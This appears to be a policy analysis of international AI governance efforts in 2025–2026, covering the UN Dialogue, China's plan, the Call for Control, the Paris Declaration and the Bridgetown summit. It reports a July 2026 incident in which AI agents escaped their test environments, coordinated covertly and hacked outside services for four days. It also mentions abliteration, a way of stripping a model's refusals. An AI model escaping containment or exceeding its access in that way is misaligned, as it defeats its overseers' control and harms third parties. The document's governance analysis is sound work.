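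López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September. It lists four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. Three cover the Dialogue's recurring subjects: digital divides, human rights and children, and cooperation. The other is that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.

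Safe and secure AI had been one of the four themes, but it did not get its own area of convergence. None of the four points mentions testing, dangerous capabilities or thresholds, although there were proposals. Two weeks later, the two people who led the safety discussion, Costa Rica's technology minister Paula Bogantes Zamora and Rebecca Finlay, the head of Partnership on AI, set out their own view in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). They want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds.

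Bogantes Zamora and Finlay could endorse that because they were speaking for themselves. The co-chairs had to describe where 163 delegations were converging, and they acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". A summary written this way will contain little that any large country opposes, even though no country has to sign it.

### Only one more meeting

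The second Dialogue is scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They have less time than their predecessors and must consult governments on the common understandings as well as run the meeting.

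It is uncertain whether the UN Dialogue will meet a third time. In the General Assembly resolution, governments decided to hold it every year, alternating between Geneva and New York. But they fixed venues only for 2026 and 2027, and said the Assembly "may" decide on continuing the arrangements when it reviews the Compact in September 2027. The experts in the July discussion therefore counted only one more meeting under the current mandate. A government that dislikes the Dialogue might be able to end it by preventing agreement on a renewal, without having to win a vote.

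Before the first session, the NYU Center on International Cooperation proposed treating both sessions as a single process that would lead to a "Global AI Governance Roadmap". The work would have three phases:

1. In the first six months, governments would agree on priorities and on the outline of the roadmap, which would have six annexes.
2. Over the next twelve months, roundtables would develop the content, with technical briefs from the UN's scientific panel on subjects such as safety thresholds.
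3. In the last six months, governments would negotiate the text and send it to the General Assembly.

If the 24 months began with the Dialogue's formal launch in September 2025, they would end just in time for the review. The first annex would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and rules on what developers disclose. The other annexes would cover information integrity, access to computing power, AI in public services, compatible regulation, and the division of work among international bodies.

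This is the most complete timetable anyone has proposed for the UN's work on AI, and the sequence is sensible. Delegates would spend the first session agreeing on what to draft, so that small missions would not have to negotiate six documents at once. The third phase is the weakness, because the plan ends in a negotiated roadmap. That would require a mandate that member states had declined to give only months earlier, when they removed negotiation of a declaration from the resolution. The centre itself described the Dialogue as a format without negotiations.

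The scientific panel would be another obstacle. The centre expected the panel to define how to evaluate models and to recommend benchmarks. But the panel's members have refused to make policy recommendations, and a safety threshold is hard to separate from policy.

The first phase is already behind schedule. The first co-chairs consulted widely, but governments did not endorse an outline for a roadmap in Geneva. Williams and Cha could still use part of the proposal by asking governments to rank a few priority areas and name a country to prepare a paper on each. That would fit within "common understandings", and nobody would have to negotiate a declaration.

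### China's action plan and new organisation

On 26 July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China published a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Most of the points concern development, including digital infrastructure, data, open-source technology, industrial uses and help for poorer countries. China also backed the UN as the main channel for governing AI and supported creating the scientific panel and the Dialogue.

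One of the thirteen points, on safety, calls for timely risk assessments, a system for testing and evaluating AI, management that varies with the level of risk, and shared information on threats and emergency responses. Several of these could become joint projects, and the information sharing overlaps with the Hiroshima code. But the plan does not specify which dangerous abilities to test for, when a risk becomes too high or which body should do the work.

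At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese officials said its purposes were to cooperate on innovation, help developing countries close the gap in AI, and coordinate countries' rules and technical standards. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at that year's APEC summit. At the July 2026 conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organisation, with Shanghai as its tentative headquarters.

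The experts in the July discussion noted that the signatories were mainly large emerging economies, with no Western country and few African ones. That is a weak result for an organisation meant to help developing countries, many of which are in Africa. The experts also saw few high-level signatories and no clear commitments, and described the launch as more of an "optics exercise". Some suggested that China had done more to build other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

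China's economic planning agency published another action plan at the 2026 conference. Its eight areas include computing, open ecosystems and "security governance", so safety is again one item in a programme mainly about development. China's domestic policy may be a better guide to its thinking on risk than these plans. According to the experts, Chinese AI law uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk found in the international safety reports. They disagreed about whether officials would need to see evidence of human-level AI before taking catastrophic risks seriously, or whether recent American models had already begun to change officials' minds.

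Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after its June summit in Washington, a few weeks before the Shanghai signing. At the Washington summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of using AI for growth. Several of the experts feared that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation would together push countries into two camps. Some also pointed out that Pax Silica had no public roadmap.

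### The three plans against the six questions

| Question | Hiroshima process | UN Dialogue | China's plan and organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Safe and trustworthy advanced AI | Discuss cooperation and close digital divides | Spread AI's benefits and coordinate its governance |
| Steps in order | Code, then reporting, but nothing after that | Two sessions, then a review | None |
| Who does it | Developers, with the OECD running the reports | The co-chairs of each session | Countries in general, then the new organisation |
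| By when | Reporting from 2025, with no final date | May and September 2027 | No dates for the safety work |
| Trigger | None | None | None |
| Who checks | Anyone who reads the reports | Nobody | Nobody |

The Hiroshima process is the most specific of the three because it is written for companies. A developer can assign "look for weaknesses after release" to a particular team. The Dialogue's conclusions are written for governments with very different needs, and a statement that cooperation is important gives an official no obvious next task.

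The UN has 193 members, the new Chinese organisation has 29 signatories, and the G7 has seven members, plus the EU and the wider group of countries that support its process. For frontier AI, the number of members matters less than which countries have jurisdiction over the developers. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The United States belongs to the G7 and China to the new organisation. Only the UN includes both, and neither government has shown much interest in settling frontier safety there.

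China's plan has the fewest details but may last longest, because it sets up an organisation that will have a headquarters and presumably staff and a budget, and governments rarely close such bodies. But the organisation depends heavily on China's support, and the signatories still have to ratify the agreement if it works like most founding treaties. The Hiroshima process can continue even if G7 leaders neglect it, as long as the OECD keeps running the questionnaire and companies keep answering it.

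The Dialogue is the least secure of the three, with no budget of its own and no guaranteed meeting after May 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) identified three threats to the UN's new bodies, all of which remain: a lack of funding, rivalry between the United States and China, and no means of enforcement. But 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva, and many would object to losing the only forum in which they have an equal place.

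### Duplication or insurance

Governments with small foreign ministries struggle to keep up with so many meetings. Between mid-June and late July 2026, following international AI policy meant tracking the G7 summit in Évian, three overlapping events in Geneva, the Shanghai conference and a series of APEC meetings. A large foreign ministry can send a different team to each, but a small one may have a single official for all digital policy, who will miss most of them or attend without having read the drafts.

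Parallel forums can also write conflicting rules. The NYU Center on International Cooperation pointed to international tax, where governments are negotiating a convention at the UN while a separate framework exists under the OECD and the G20. It expected supporters of the Hiroshima process to worry about competition from the UN in the same way. The centre counted 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide by November 2025, but most are national policies rather than rival international plans.

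There are good arguments against a single forum, however. Brookings' *Should the UN govern global AI?* argues that the UN should work in parallel with other efforts, not displace them. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly*, preferred that the UN concentrate on access and capacity-building while flexible networks of governments and experts do the rest. If all the work had gone through the G7, it would have suffered a setback in summer 2026. With several forums, a hostile host or a failed negotiation stops only part of the work.

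Having several forums protects against the failure of one only if another can take over its work. This seems likely for access and skills, because the UN, China and the AI summits all work on them. It is much less likely for frontier safety. If companies stopped answering the OECD's questionnaire, neither the UN Dialogue nor the Chinese organisation would have anything similar to replace it. The forums also share a weakness, since a serious quarrel between Washington and Beijing would damage the UN talks and make it harder to connect the G7's work with China's.

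The forums could reduce duplication by reusing one another's work. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay suggest that the UN build a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. The OECD (2026) has also offered to contribute to the Dialogue's themes. A country that has never regulated AI could then start from questions that developers already answer, and developers would not have to write a new report for every forum.

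Incident reporting is already the most promising subject for cooperation between rivals, and it would suit this approach. The Hiroshima code and China's 2025 plan both include sharing information about incidents or threats, G7 leaders discussed it at Évian, and the OECD already has a set of categories. China does not belong to the OECD and may not want to adopt its categories unchanged. Williams and Cha could propose incident reporting as one of the UN's priority areas and ask one G7 country and China to draft a shared definition before May.

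## Calls for mandatory testing and an international body, autumn 2026

The G7, UN and Chinese plans contain very little about what governments should do when a frontier model causes serious trouble. This became urgent in summer 2026 because AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. Leaders responded that autumn with two new texts, a Security Council meeting and a special UN summit. All of this happened outside the AI summit series, whose next meeting, in Geneva, was not due until June 2027.

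### The incidents of summer 2026

Leaders wrote in the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", published by the President of Finland on 21 September, that capable AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests, exploited security flaws and broken into real systems. They did not name a company, but the description closely fits an incident in July, when a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. The UN's scientific panel described the episode in a brief, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

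The models operated on the internet unchecked for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece from the office of US Rep. Lieu. On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, whose name was already on the Call, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health statistics.

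The leaders' second reason for acting was that scientists and executives were warning that AI development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. Staff at several rival AI companies had issued a similar warning in July. Fortune reported that they wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the tools that would let the world "pace" development, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them.

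The July agents escaped during testing, which matters for judging the leaders' requests. Requiring developers to test a model before release protects the public from a dangerous product, but it does much less to stop a model from causing harm from inside the developer's test environment, unless someone also checks that the environment is secure.

### What the Call asks for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, led the Call. It fits on a page and has three demands:

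1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have scientific expertise and evaluations they can trust.
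3. UN members should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model's capabilities cross certain thresholds.

In the Call, the leaders asked companies to make testing mandatory. A company can require its own staff to test, as many safety frameworks already do, but only a law can require it of every developer. None of the leaders promised such a law in the Call. Some could act without waiting for anyone else because they have AI developers in their own countries, such as Cohere in Canada, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

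The Call also doesn't specify what should happen when a model fails its test. A developer might have to fix the model, restrict who can use it or abandon it, and some of these outcomes would cost far more than others. An official drafting a law would have to settle this first.

The demand on the UN is the most ambitious, but also the most cautiously worded, because members need only "explore" an institution. The institution's power to convene states is the closest a group of governments had come to the kind of trigger a good plan needs. If one threshold were the ability to take over another organisation's servers without human help, a tester would have to find that ability in a model and report it to the institution. The institution would then verify the result and convene the states. Governments would first have to agree on how to define the threshold, which they did not manage to do before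 the Paris summit in 2025. They would also have to require developers to report results that a home government might prefer to keep secret.

The states could decide anything at the meeting, or nothing. This makes the trigger easier to accept than a rule that development must stop, because no government gives up a decision in advance. The trigger could still be valuable, because an emergency meeting within days is much better than waiting for the next annual summit, especially if the states have already agreed who attends and who presents the evidence. The drawback is that developers would not have to pause while the states talk.

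### Who signed and who stayed away

The Finnish list of 21 September has leaders or ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission. When the Dutch government published the Call the next day, Stanciuc counted 21 countries. By 20 November the number had risen to 32, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

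The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among the Call's first signatories. Four of the ten countries that took part in the Bletchley testing statement signed: Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Bahrain also signed, so support for the Call extended beyond rich countries with AI safety institutes.

The signatories have few frontier developers to regulate, but the leading developers want customers in their countries. A developer that wants to sell in Germany, Canada and Australia might accept a common test for access to all three, even if its own government would never require one. Making the test a condition of access would take laws or purchasing rules, which the Call does not contain.

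### The Security Council, 23 September

France used its rotating presidency of the Security Council that month to convene a meeting on AI and international security. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. France argued that AI belonged before the Council, which deals with threats to peace, because the technology was making it easier to obtain knowledge in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

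The invited speakers were Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had hacked. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported several specific proposals:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
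- Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing warnings with governments and operators of critical infrastructure.
- Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states assess frontier models.

*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bengio also called for licensing of frontier AI, which would require developers to satisfy a regulator before they act. Altman endorsed a similar standard without a regulator, telling the Council that companies should not build systems unless they have strong evidence that they can align, monitor and control them. This test is demanding because it applies before a model exists. After July, an official could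 reasonably ask what evidence OpenAI had collected before running its agents.

The governments were much further apart than the experts. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, summarised what five of them told the Council:

| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| France | States should make rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent, because people will get the full benefits only with regulation in place |
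| China | Countries should cooperate more closely and give development and safety equal weight |
| Russia | Each state should decide on controls for itself, and talks should be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments |
| United States | Rapid progress at the frontier is no reason to pause |

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. His warning is hard to reconcile with the institution proposed in the Call two days earlier. All five countries in the table are permanent members of the Council and can veto its resolutions, so the Council is unlikely to create such an institution. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, but an institution without the American government's cooperation would struggle to verify anything about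 American models.

Washington accepts some kinds of cooperation. The Center also described a narrow deal on AI incidents between the United States and China, which reject each other's broader plans. Bengio and Altman had both raised the subject of incidents.

### The Paris Declaration, 9 November

France's President Macron then hosted a smaller meeting at which governments and companies signed a text together. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments:

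- Bahrain
- Canada
- Finland
- France
- Japan
- the Netherlands
- Norway
- Sierra Leone
- the United Kingdom

The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. More have joined since. Global Issues reported that 17 states and 10 developers had endorsed the text by 20 November. Three days later Macron, who referred to it as the Paris Call, put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

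France, Japan and the United Kingdom, three of the six powers missing from the Call, signed. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, and a government text alone could not have brought them in. But only four of the ten companies in the Bletchley testing statement signed on the day.

The signatories made commitments on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, on responsibility and accountability, and on incident reporting with early warning. Some of the wording is firm, but the rest lets each signatory decide later how much to do, if anything.

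| Undertaking | Who | Firm or hedged | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a common framework for evaluation and risk management | Everyone | Firm | Nobody has the job of leading the work |
| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository | Everyone | Firm | Covers only findings that are not sensitive |
| Ensure strict compliance with safety standards, with independent evaluation | Everyone | Firm | Applies to standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
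| Disclose what models can do, their limits and their known risks | Developers | Firm | No required level of detail |
| Have a way to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Developers | Firm | Covers only operations within the developer's control |
| Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Governments | Firm | Covers concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |
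| Support evaluation by independent experts | Developers | Hedged | "Where appropriate", "as appropriate" and in line with existing practice |
| Make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage | Governments | Hedged | They "recognize the need" |
| Classify incidents in the same way and share information quickly | Everyone | Hedged | They "recognize the value" |
| Create a mechanism for cooperating on incidents | Everyone | Hedged | They see value in exploring whether it would help |

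None of these commitments has a deadline, even though the signatories wrote of the urgency of "tangible and immediate results". A company could therefore spend five years working on its shutdown mechanism and still be meeting its commitment.

The duty to comply with safety standards, which sounds the toughest, depends on what standards each country already has. Developers in France have duties under the EU's AI Act, but in a country with no standards for frontier models, the duty to comply requires almost nothing. The duty to have a shutdown mechanism is better drafted because it doesn't depend on any government and an auditor could check it with a drill.

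Under the Declaration, OpenAI would have needed a way to stop its agents during internal tests, which is where they escaped in the July incident. But someone has to notice an escape before stopping it, and these models operated unchecked for four days. The requirement also covers only operations within a developer's control, which could exclude software that an agent has left running on another company's servers. The early-warning system, which has the weakest wording in the text, would have been useful to Hugging Face if OpenAI had detected the agents and sent an alert at once.

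The Declaration lists the Call among the efforts it builds on but leaves out the Call's main demand. It does not require testing before release, set capability thresholds or create a new international institution. Some companies would probably not have signed if it had included firm language on independent evaluation. The Declaration instead gives the existing Network of institutes a role in making test methods and results comparable, which is sensible because the members already do this work.

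Developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove an open model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", a technique for altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of publishing weights. Hugging Face and Mistral AI, whose businesses depend partly on open models, could sign this compromise without changing what they do.

Macron later argued, in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, that companies should have to agree to the text's principles to get access to markets. That would put pressure on companies that have not signed, but France could not impose such a condition alone because it shares a single market with 26 other countries. A company could also sign a loosely worded text and gain access without becoming any safer.

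### The Bridgetown summit, 23 November

Two weeks later, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The organisers did not plan a negotiated outcome. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said beforehand that the aim was to open discussion of a framework that countries could use to build their own safety arrangements. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said, according to Global Issues. The organisers expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend, and they kept military uses off the agenda.

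More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to Tan (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. At the end, Guterres called on UN members to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", which would include:

- safety measures and standards that countries have in common
- similar methods of testing
- minimum rules on what developers disclose
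- independent evaluators and oversight for the most advanced models
- help for every country to carry all of this out

Guterres wanted governments to develop the multilateral framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). None of the autumn's other international proposals set a deadline for governments, but this one is a request from an official who leaves office at the end of December. No government agreed to it, and nobody is assigned to write a first draft. The new Secretary-General will have to decide whether to adopt the deadline.

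Guterres's one-year deadline would fall in November 2027, two months after the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact. The simplest way to keep that deadline achievable would be to put the framework on the agenda of the UN's second Dialogue in May.

Participants also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urging governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. They proposed that several countries in a region share a pool of the processors that run AI models. Developing countries need help with safety. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures cited by Gill.

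Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made a demand that larger countries had mostly overlooked. In a conversation with Guterres, she agreed that a developer should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a model in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of buying the technology.

A contract could give Barbados that power over a model its ministries and banks rent from a developer, but it could not stop an agent running elsewhere from attacking the bank. In that case, compensation and warnings from other countries would matter more. The Paris signatories recognised only that the law needs to clarify responsibility, "including where harm crosses borders". Barbados is also a tiny market, and a developer might rather lose it than accept an unusual contract. Caribbean countries would have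 a stronger position if they negotiated together.

Supporters of the autumn texts have presented them as parts of one effort. Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, said that the Bridgetown summit heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The proposed framework includes independent evaluation and common testing, but countries may use it as they like, so it falls far short of mandatory testing. Gill's description suggests that the UN chose this looser form deliberately.

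### The White House accord

The United States took a different approach. On 29 September, six days after the Security Council meeting, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

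The accord is voluntary. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits and scrutiny by their boards, while the White House considered giving the accord legal force. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) also reported that legislation could follow. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the administration prefers for now to work with companies instead of regulating them, and the vice president praised this choice at the launch. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less flattering and described the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

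The administration then set dates, which the Call and the Paris Declaration had not done. On 3 December the White House said all six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These steps are modest, but in January anyone will be able to ask Google or Meta for the name of its auditor. A minor weakness is that the auditors have to be in place a month before the standards are due. A bigger one is that the companies choose and pay their own auditors. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, but the law there sets rules on independence and penalties for breaking them.

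Trump has shown no interest in extending the approach through international rules. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026). The accord is therefore between one government and companies based in its territory, and foreign governments are not party to it, even if their hospitals rent an American model.

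The accord could still be useful abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both signed it, also signed the Paris Declaration, where they promised to disclose their models' known risks and to support outside evaluation where appropriate. If they gave the Paris governments a summary of the new auditors' findings, those governments would get evidence about frontier models without asking Washington to join anything.

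### A global agreement through the G20

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has the most ambitious aim. In the week of the Call, he said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, Stanciuc reported. The G20 is an attractive forum because it includes all six powers missing from the Call's first list.

The G20 also works by consensus, so Burnham would need agreement from a US administration that rejects global governance and robust regulation. He could go ahead without the United States, as the other leaders did in Johannesburg in 2025, but an agreement without the Americans would leave out most frontier AI companies.

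A narrower agreement has a better chance. The United States and China already have their own deal on incidents, the Paris signatories have recognised the value of a common classification, and a shared way to report incidents would not require any country to regulate its developers. The UK could ask the G20 to agree a common definition and a list of contact points by the leaders' summit, and leave testing before release to a smaller group. That would fall well short of what most people understand by a global agreement on AI, so Burnham could find it hard to present as a success.

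### What returned from the 2023 list

According to the UK government's chair's statement, participants at Bletchley put off eight "more ambitious policies" until the Korean and French summits. Most of these policies reappeared in some form in autumn 2026, often with a different person responsible.

| Policy deferred in 2023 | Form in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal footing for commitments, and common standards | Call: common standards. Paris: compliance with whatever standards national authorities set |
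| Proof of safety before release | Call: mandatory testing, with no consequence for failing. Altman and Bengio went further as individuals |
| Government tests during training, and forecasts of capabilities | Paris: developers monitor new capabilities and can shut a model down during training |
| Reproducible standards for how often systems fail | Paris: test results in a comparable format, but no acceptable failure rate |
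| Tests in the setting of use, and an off-switch | Bridgetown: tests in local conditions. Paris: a shutdown mechanism at the developer |
| Risks and benefits of open-source models | Paris: signatories acknowledge both |
| Interference with elections | Absent from the Call and the Paris Declaration |
| Benefits for everyone | Call, Paris and Bridgetown |

The proposal for an off-switch changed the most. In 2023 participants wanted one in critical infrastructure, so that the operator of a power station, for example, could turn off an AI system that malfunctioned. The Paris developers promised a switch that they would control themselves, which can stop a model for every customer at once. These two switches protect against different failures, and Mottley's version would add a third switch, controlled by the country that buys the service.

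Early testing came back in a weaker form. The 2023 policy made governments responsible for it, but under the Paris text developers will watch for dangerous abilities themselves, with no obligation to tell anyone during training. It was strange to leave this to the companies alone after an escape from a test environment.

Some of the autumn's most useful ideas were not on the 2023 list, including shared incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and the institution that would convene states when a model crosses a threshold. These ideas deal with how to respond when something has gone wrong or is about to, whereas most of the 2023 policies were meant to stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. The change probably reflects experience, because governments had real incidents to discuss by September 2026.

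Some governments, though, accepted less on testing before release than they had three years earlier. The UK, France and Japan took part in the Bletchley statement, which the UK presented as an agreement on "state-led testing" of the next models before release. In Paris, the same three governments signed a text in which developers support outside evaluation only where appropriate. The United States also took part at Bletchley, but it had not signed the Call or the Paris Declaration when they were published.
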